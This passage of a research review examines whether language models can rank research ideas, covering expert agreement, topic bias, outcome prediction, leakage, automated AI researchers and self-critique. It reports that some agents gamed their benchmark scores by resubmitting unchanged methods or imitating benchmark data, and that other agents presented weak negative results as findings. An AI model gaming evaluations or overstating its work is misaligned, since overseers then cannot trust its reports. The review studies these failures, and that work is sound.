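Chen and colleagues compared model and expert judgments directly, which the health studies did not do, but they used research proposals rather than research priorities. On their platform, Ideation Arena, 105 computer science researchers voted on pairs of proposals written by AI systems, and 14 models then judged the same pairs. For overall quality, the researchers chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in, which is close to the choice a funder makes. Each model earned one point for picking the expert's choice and half a point whenever the expert had declared a tie. The table gives each model's points as a percentage of the maximum.

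| Judge | Overall quality | Novelty | Feasibility | Significance | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 69.3 |
| Grok 4 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 65.5 | 62.7 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 65.1 | 64.3 | 57.9 | 62.6 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
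| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.6 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 64.4 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 57.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.1 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.3 | 62.2 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
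| Random guessing | 50.6 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.1 |

Eleven of the 14 judges scored between 62% and 66% on overall quality. The judges did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues suspect that models have trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but have weak methods. No judge reached 66% on significance, the criterion closest to the importance of a research direction.

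Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. How serious a failing that is depends on how well the experts agree with each other. Where at least two experts had judged a pair, their agreement on overall quality was 56.8%. If each expert independently picks the more popular proposal with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.568 when p is about 0.68. Even a judge that always picked the more popular proposal would then match a single expert's vote no more than about 68% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher than that, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for expert agreement.

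Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. With so few ties in their data, that alpha would normally correspond to agreement well above 70%. The pairs with several votes may have been unusually close, or the two statistics may treat ties differently. The best judges have room to improve if alpha is the better guide, but if the lower agreement figure is right, they already match single votes about as well as any judge can.

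The ranking of the judges is not stable either. When Chen and colleagues reran 11 of them on 500 pairs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from first of the 11 to seventh. The rerun left out Gemini 3 Pro Preview because its original interface was no longer available. Skill at judging proposals also wasn't associated with skill at writing them. The experts liked GPT-5.1's proposals best, but it ranked ninth as a judge, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked tenth of 24 systems as a writer.

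All the proposals were for new methods in computer science, and the two in each pair were based on the same set of papers. These percentages may not apply to ranking whole research areas, which requires choosing between problems rather than between two ways to tackle the same one.

### The topics that models favour

A model can agree with experts fairly often and still favour particular topics. Such a preference would distort a ranking of research areas more than a comparison of two proposals on one subject. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) tested for this using 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B each scored every article five times on the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment, which considers rigour, originality and significance. Thelwall averaged each model's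 scores for each article, split the articles at the median score, and tested which words in titles and abstracts were more common in one half than the other, correcting for the large number of tests. The table shows some of the results for GPT-OSS.

| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles | Share of lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
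| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Articles about viruses, genes and cells tended to score well, while surveys and studies of patients or students tended to score badly. The pattern also appeared within single journals. The word "gene" was associated with higher scores in four of the 15 journals, and "patients" with lower scores in six. Differences between journals might still explain some of the pattern, since a journal about viruses could be more selective.

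These patterns don't prove bias. Thelwall defines a biased score as one that differs systematically from the correct score, which might be the average score from a large group of experts. He had no expert scores for these articles, and experts' scores may follow the same patterns. In the UK's 2021 assessment, experts also seemed to give lower scores to qualitative research and work on education.

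Because he had no standard to judge the models against, he compared them with each other. For each article, he subtracted Gemma's score from GPT-OSS's and looked for words associated with a large or small difference. "Virus" appeared in 7.6% of the articles that GPT-OSS rated relatively higher and 4.6% of the others. "Learning", usually in "machine learning", appeared in 4.2% of the articles that Gemma rated relatively higher and 2.0% of the others.

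The equation x = v + b + e makes the argument plain. Average the scores for one topic over many articles, so that the random error e disappears. The two models' averages then differ by

(v + b₁) − (v + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

The true value v cancels, so nobody has to know it. If the difference is not zero, then b₁ or b₂ is nonzero and at least one model is biased on that topic, but the difference alone is not enough to tell which. Thelwall applied the same reasoning to one model with two inputs. Gemma rated articles about patients relatively higher from their abstracts than from their full texts, so at least one of those inputs produces biased scores.

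GPT-OSS spread its scores more widely than Gemma, at least between journals, and this alone would exaggerate the difference between the models on any topic that both scored high or both scored low. But the wider spread can't explain the whole difference. If it did, "questionnaire", which was strongly associated with low scores from both models, should be near the top of the list of words associated with higher scores from Gemma than from GPT-OSS, but it is not among the first 20.

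Agreement between the models would not have shown that they were unbiased. If b₁ = b₂, the difference is zero whether both biases are absent or both are large. GPT-OSS and Gemma agree about most topics, including high scores for work on genes and cells and low scores for questionnaires. The articles may deserve those scores, or the models may share a bias, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's cannot distinguish between these explanations. Thelwall warns that evaluators who use several models may still be left with the biases those models share.

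### Expert rankings of AI safety research

Readers can check a model's ranking of AI safety research against *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 105 technical research areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated the importance and tractability of areas they knew, on scales from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

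| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
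| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Three people rated the importance of the first area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, and all gave it the maximum score of 5. If one of them had given it 4, its promise score would have fallen to 19.83 and its rank to third. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

The way the panel was chosen creates another problem. Invitations began with the first authors of key papers in each area, and respondents were asked to rate only areas in which they had expertise. About one in ten of those invited took part. Each area's score therefore comes largely from people who had chosen to work on it, and different people scored different areas. In the CHNRI method, every scorer can mark every idea, which makes the scores easier to compare.

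Even so, the survey could be useful to the author in the invented exercise. All three of her models ranked multi-agent safety last, but the specialists consistently rated research on interactions between agents highly. She would have to be careful when matching areas by name, because her "scalable oversight" differs from the survey's oversight and monitoring of agents. She would also have to give her models the survey's definitions, because a ranking based on importance alone could differ from the promise scores even if it matched the specialists' importance ratings. For example, some areas that aim at a deep understanding of models' internal workings rated high on importance but low on tractability. The survey came out in May 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it.

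A 2026 Delphi study had a much larger panel, with 272 experts considering 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. This study ranked risks rather than research priorities, and the two rankings can differ because researchers may have no useful way to spend another $10 million on a grave risk, while a smaller risk may have a cheap solution.

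### What a match with experts can show

If a model scored all 105 areas and came close to the specialists' ranking, a funder could use it to predict how such a panel would rank a similar list, saving months of work. The funder would first need to check that the model also came close to panel rankings on lists it had not seen.

Whether the match also makes the experts' ranking more likely to be right is another matter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the experts are right change as follows:

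odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the experts are right) / P(match if they are wrong)

A model that has absorbed the experts' opinions from their papers will agree with them about as often when they are wrong as when they are right, so its agreement barely changes the odds that they are right. Agreement raises those odds only to the extent that the model would have detected a mistake, for example by taking into account evidence that the experts had overlooked.

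Song and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that AI tools can be very helpful when they "validate" collective human opinion, although they don't propose any current tool as a gold standard. The models in the two health studies could not have copied the published rankings, because both papers appeared after the researchers had questioned the models. But many of the ideas behind those rankings were presumably already in print. Song and colleagues describe ChatGPT as drawing on collective human knowledge, so some of the agreement they found may be between the experts and earlier papers in their field.

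The disagreements may be more informative. The pandemic panel gave supply chains far more weight than ChatGPT did, and Song and colleagues think that recent experience of COVID-19 shaped the panel's choices. ChatGPT's stated last update was September 2021, before much of that experience, so the experts probably had relevant information that the model lacked. A panel can also be wrong where a model is right, because its members may share assumptions. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted entirely of specialists in traditional medicine, who may be reluctant to doubt the promise of their own field. If a model rated the field's ideas lower, the panel's scores could not show whether the model was right or lacked knowledge of the field.

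## Model rankings compared with later results

Experimental results don't depend on the judgment of a model or an expert panel, so they can reveal mistakes the two may share. Researchers can have a model rank ideas before anyone has tried them, then wait for the results and count how often it was right. To save time, they can instead use results that came out after the model's training ended. In the best-developed tests of this kind, the model predicts which of two methods for solving the same problem will work better, which is a narrower choice than the one a funder faces.

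### Which method will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to answer requests it should refuse). The model being tested has to predict which idea did better on more of the benchmarks (standard tests with numerical results). Both ideas in a pair appeared in the same paper's results. The researchers dropped ties and had students check the test questions against the original papers. This left 1,585 pairs for testing, and they set aside another 6,000 for training.

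Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. This rule lowers the score that a model can expect from guessing. A model that tosses a coin each time picks the winner twice in 1/2 × 1/2 of pairs, or 25%. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero. Only a model with firm preferences that have nothing to do with the outcome would score 50%. In general,

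score = c × a

where c is the share of pairs on which the verdict survives the swap, and a is the model's accuracy on those pairs.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored about 52%, even with a program that searched for relevant earlier papers and summarised them. Other leading models of the time, including o3, did about as well. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but the untrained models may have had some skill that the scoring rule doesn't capture. A score of 52% is equivalent to guessing only if the models almost never changed their verdicts. If GPT-4.1 kept its verdict on 80% of pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of those, and a user who tossed a coin for the rest would be right 62% of the time.

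Further training on the 6,000 earlier pairs, with the winning idea in each marked, raised GPT-4.1's score substantially, to 77.0% (with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way). The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that the pairs don't contain a simple pattern that any model could learn.

The trained model was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. This suggests it wasn't simply favouring newer ideas, a possible shortcut because papers usually report that their own method beats older ones. It did favour complex and specialised ideas. The model was right 80.6% of the time when the winner was the idea more closely tailored to a specific task, compared with 62.0% when the loser was.

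### Twenty-nine pairs against twenty-two

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs from the test set, spending about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%, a gap the paper calls large.

The experts got 22 pairs right and the system got 29. The 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system. Since both judged the same pairs, the fairest comparison uses only the pairs where one was right and the other wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the system alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The system's lead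 would pass the usual 5% significance test only if the experts alone were right on at most one pair. The result is decent evidence that the system is no worse than a panel of experts at this task, but weak evidence that it is better.

The experts agreed with each other only somewhat more than they would have by chance. On average, an expert's verdict matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. If five people toss coins, each toss matches the majority 69% of the time on average. The experts therefore had some opinions in common, but their majority verdict was right no more than half the time.

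A final test used 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method. Researchers had run the experiments, and the system picked the winner in 21 pairs, or 63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 78%. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the existing method won, because always picking that method might do just as well.

### Learning from outcomes and learning from explanations

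In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran a similar test with much smaller models. They collected 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that listed results on public benchmarks, and kept 869 for testing. They asked about one benchmark at a time and used the same two-order rule. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 77.1% after training on the outcomes of past pairs.

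The paper's abstract gives a score of 30% for untrained models, while its introduction gives 20.13%. The first is Llama 3.1 8B's score and the second is Qwen3-8B's, both when answering directly. Qwen3-8B scored 25% when it reasoned first. The abstract's contrast between 30% and 77.1% therefore compares Llama before training with Qwen after it. The same training raised Llama's score only to 56.5%.

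GPT-5 was no more accurate when one idea had beaten the other by a wide margin, so close results don't explain its errors. It was right on 62% of the closest pairs and 56% of the most lopsided ones. The trained Qwen model was right on 71% and 85%, respectively.

Both studies also trained models on written explanations, with much worse results. The two columns below come from different test sets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

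| What the model learned from | GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B (Mule and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.4% | 20.1% (25.3% with reasoning) |
| Which idea won | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Explanations by a language model that reached the right answer | 48.0% (its own) | 25.5% (written by GPT-5) |
| Explanations taken from research papers | not tested | 37.5% |
| Explanations from papers, then rewards for correct answers | not tested | 71.4% |

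To produce the training material, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write several explanations for each past pair and discarded those that ended with the wrong winner. This method can work in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number, but when there are only two possible answers, bad reasoning is right half the time. Suppose that 10% of a model's explanations are sound and always correct, and that the other 90% are no better than coin tosses. Then 55% of all explanations reach the right answer, but fewer than one in five of those are sound. A model trained on them would mostly learn to write plausible arguments, which Wen and colleagues suspect is what happened. The record of which idea won, by contrast, gives the model new information about how the experiment turned out.

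The last row of the table supports this account. Mule and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model write its own reasoning and rewarding it for correct predictions. But the rewards did not make its explanations trustworthy. One version often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. A funder could put some trust in such a model's record of correct predictions without trusting its reasons.

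Some of the skill carries over to new material. The best small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% scored by GPT-4.1 without training on the task, but GPT-4.1 with that training had scored 77.0%. On benchmarks outside NLP, the best small model's score fell to 49% and GPT-5's to 46%.

### Results the model may already have read

A model's training text may include the paper that reports the result it is asked to predict, which makes the test unfair. This problem is called leakage. For example, a current model asked to rank the research directions of 2018 may put first the ones that its training text describes as successes, which would make the ranking look far-sighted even though it is not a forecast.

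The usual way to ensure that a model hasn't already read the results is to use only those published after its cut-off date, when its training text ends. Every test pair in Wen and colleagues' study includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's cut-off date, and their search program could retrieve only earlier papers. Mule and colleagues' main test lacks this protection because they split the ideas from each period between training and testing. Both sets therefore cover the same years, and the models may have read the papers beforehand. A score of 77.1% on that test shows that a model can tell stronger from weaker ideas of the same era, but not that it can predict results. Their test outside NLP used results reported from 2024 on, partly to deal with this problem. Scores were much lower there, which could be due to the later dates, the change of field or a larger share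 of close contests.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared model performance before and after the cut-off date, using 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than the models in the studies above and has a cut-off date of August 2025. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of four approaches would achieve an advance, it was right 79.2% of the time for advances after its cut-off date, compared with 25% expected by chance. When it had to say whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by answering "no" to every question.

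Its scores on advances from before the cut-off date were only slightly higher, at about 83% and 50%, so leakage did little to raise them. The wording of the questions may explain why the model did no better than chance on advances it could have read about. The false statements are altered versions of true ones. In one example, GPT-5.4 rejected a correct claim about how certain opioid drugs would behave in mice and accepted an altered version of it. A person with excellent judgement about which research will succeed could get such details wrong.

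The high score on choosing an approach is limited evidence for funders because the question includes the fact that somebody will reach the goal, which a funder doesn't know. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach without a list of options, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did. Wu and colleagues found that giving models more of the earlier literature improved their forecasts but left large errors.

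### How ideas look before and after the work

The tests so far take published results as given. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, instead had people carry out research ideas. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts rated NLP research ideas written by other experts or by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and preferred the system's. Each of 43 researchers chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it. Experts had written 19 of the assigned ideas, and the system had written 24. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, scored the papers from 1 to 10.

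| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Stricter reviewing of finished papers cannot explain the difference, since the human ideas went through the same reviews and their scores barely fell, except on the overall measure. Once the projects were finished, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The study supports the claim that the AI ideas were initially overrated, but does not establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

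The reviewers' comments suggest why. Experts rating a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting the results would be. When they read the finished paper, they could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage. Some of the AI ideas had also received higher scores for ambitious plans that proved impractical. Six of them proposed studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

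An appendix contains the most important result for anyone who ranks ideas, the correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work. It was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas, a correlation that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight. Each idea had only a few reviewers, and noise in their scores would weaken any correlation. Even so, expert ratings of the proposals were little use for predicting which projects would turn out well. Studies that check a model's ranking of proposals against expert opinion, such as the studies of expert panels, therefore use a standard with the same weakness.

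The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, and the system that wrote the AI ideas is now old. A more recent paper, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), found a related problem in automated judging. It compared research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that saw only the text chose the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this.

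### Ideas that other researchers later pursue

Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of work. Checking whether other researchers later pursue a model's ideas takes much less. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, which runs this test on 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cut-off dates, for a total of 624 cases. In each case, a model receives earlier papers on the topic and proposes five ideas. A model judge then compares the ideas with papers from roughly the next four months and counts a match if the problem and method are close enough.

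When GPT-4.1 worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 75.6% of cases, and 29.7% of all its ideas did. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, were 95.4% and 55.3%. Qwen probably isn't that much better at predicting research, and its higher scores may be partly due to vaguer ideas. Another model, which didn't see the later papers, rated Qwen's ideas at 6.5 and GPT-4.1's at 3.6 on a scale from 0 (very specific) to 12 (very broad). Across all the forecasts rated this way, the most specific ideas matched a later paper 20.5% of the time and the broadest 40.6%. A very broad prediction, such as that researchers will find new ways to make language models more reliable, is almost certain to come true but doesn't help anyone decide what to fund.

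Deciding what counts as a match is difficult too. Eight people who judged matches in an earlier version of the experiment agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135). Leakage is also possible, since the models' training data may have included some of the later papers. However, the newest model in the comparison, Qwen3.5-9B, was presumably the most likely to have been trained on them, and it scored lowest.

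Even a perfect score would measure only an idea's popularity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not show that an idea has scientific value. Researchers may crowd into a topic because it is fashionable or because the experiments are cheap. Most papers that appear within four months of a cut-off date were probably under way before it, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model can detect work already in progress. It would also count an important idea that nobody pursues as a failed forecast, even though a grant may add most by funding such an idea.

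### When models do the research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 had AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps without help, carry out research themselves. Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 but had opposite results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report the experiment in which Anthropic's automated researchers outperformed 28 human ones at reducing misbehaviour such as deception. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and saw the scores. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

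(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The improvements seem to be real, because for all ten kinds of misbehaviour the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The comparison with humans is less fair. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds and could not revise an idea after seeing how it scored, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good, chance alone would make the best of them look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. On three of the seven kinds, no human idea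 both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The researchers also gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 new runs and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. This comparison is the part of the study closest to setting priorities, and it suggests that the agents can choose a promising approach without help when they can test it quickly. Some agents also cheated to raise their scores. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance or built training data that imitated the benchmark.

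*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which agents also outperformed human researchers on a problem with a measurable score. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. The tasks were the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' findings were not public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each question and write a paper about it. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

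The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments without help, and they proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

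Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference in the model can't explain the contrast. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try a method, see a numerical result and try again, whereas those in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to judge for themselves whether an experiment answered the question, when to abandon an approach and when the work was good enough. Setting research priorities requires more of this kind of judgement.

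### Questions without a benchmark

In nearly all of these tests, someone else had already chosen the question. Wen and colleagues' system can predict which of two interpretability methods will score higher on an interpretability benchmark, but no benchmark compares interpretability with scalable oversight, so the system can't help the author in the invented exercise decide whether interpretability should be funded first.

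Benchmarks also measure only part of what people care about. In its summary of the study of automated researchers, Anthropic notes that even the more open-ended evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A method could therefore score best on every benchmark in the study and still do little to reduce real-world misbehaviour.

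Failure may be hard to notice where no good benchmark exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people struggle to evaluate the results of much of the research needed to make AI safe. If this research were automated, it could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither humans nor models detect, and its users would wrongly believe that they had succeeded.

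Chen and colleagues give scalable oversight as an example of research that is hard to evaluate with public benchmarks. All three models in the invented exercise ranked it first. A funder who favoured the directions where models' predictions had most often been correct would move money from scalable oversight to problems that already have benchmarks, regardless of which mattered more.

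## How self-critique works and when it improves an answer

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received plenty of good criticism but did little with it beyond adding caveats. An author who asks a model to criticise and revise its own priority list therefore needs both a sound objection and a change that improves the list.

### The loop and the abilities it needs

*Self-Refine* (2023) gave the loop its standard form. A single model, with no extra training, writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps until it meets a stopping condition. The paper's examples include making a conversational reply more engaging and making a program run faster.

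Suppose that Model B in the invented exercise puts interpretability first on the grounds that hardly anyone works on it, and that this claim is false. To repair its list, the model has to notice that something in its argument is wrong, locate the false claim, and work out where interpretability belongs without it. A failure at any point leaves the list as bad as before, so the share of wrong answers that the model repairs is roughly

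c = P(notice) × P(locate, having noticed) × P(repair, having located)

A model that succeeds at these steps 60%, 70% and 70% of the time repairs only 29% of its wrong answers. The formula is a simplification, because a model can also reach the right answer by solving the problem again without finding its mistake.

Finding an error seems to be harder for models than correcting it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) cites research by Tyen and colleagues in which models could not find errors in reasoning but could correct them once shown where they were.

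### When a second look lowers accuracy

A model that revises its answers will also spoil some that were right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived a formula for the net effect, which in simpler notation is

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, b is the share of right answers that the revision spoils, and c is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. (This b is not the recurring error in x = v + b + e.) A model with a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.3 first gets 80 out of 100 questions right. It then spoils 8 of those and repairs 6 of the 20 wrong answers, which leaves 78 right. Accuracy falls even though the model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

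Revision raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy a is below c/(b + c), which is 75% in this example. The same limit applies to further rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds by assuming that b and c stay constant. A model that starts at 80% then falls to 78%, 76.8% and so on towards 75%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 66% and so on towards 75%.

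Yang and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers. But because 93.6% of its first answers were right, the newly wrong answers outnumbered the corrected ones, and its accuracy fell to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

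The wording of the prompt changes both rates. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the rates over three benchmarks. The last column gives the initial accuracy below which those average rates would produce a gain.

| Second prompt | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Gain if first accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 9.1% | 29.3% | 76% |
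| Encourages confidence in the answer | 3.8% | 14.6% | 79% |
| Asks for errors in the answer | 32.2% | 48.7% | 60% |

The prompt asking Llama to find errors, which is closest to the author's request in the invented exercise, corrected the most wrong answers but also made almost a third of the right ones wrong. Llama changed its answers more often without getting better at choosing which ones to change.

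### Knowing when to stop

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes became less accurate when they tried.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the gains in earlier studies depended on access to the correct answers. If researchers stop the loop as soon as an answer is correct, the model can't change it to a wrong one, so b is zero and the formula becomes a + (1 − a)c. The model in the worked example then rises from 80% to 86% instead of falling to 78%, entirely because of the answer key. The critique may not even matter, since on a question with four options, a model that learns its first choice was wrong and picks another at random will be right a third of the time.

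*Review of Self-Correction for LLMs*, a blog post, reports that Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier self-correction method without the answer key. The gains disappeared once the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. Anyone revising a list of research priorities also has no answer key.

### What later tests found

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares self-correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several datasets. The table gives accuracy for a plain first answer, averaged over several models, then the change in percentage points with each method. HotpotQA tests factual knowledge, MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K, and HumanEval tests programming.

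| Method | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain first answer | 80.8% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.5 | −2.5 | −12.6 |
| RCI (critique, then improvement) | −1.1 | −3.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| CoVe (the model writes and answers check questions) | +2.3 | −1.4 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | not tested |
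| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 | not tested |
| Reflexion with tools | +7.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 | not tested |
| RARR (revision after a search) | +4.7 | +0.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 | +4.6 |

Self-Refine helped on all six datasets where Tie and colleagues tried it, including two that are not in the table. Two other methods that use no outside information mostly lowered accuracy, so the effect of self-critique depends on the method. On GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning in a single answer improved accuracy as much as Self-Refine did, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning rather than the criticism.

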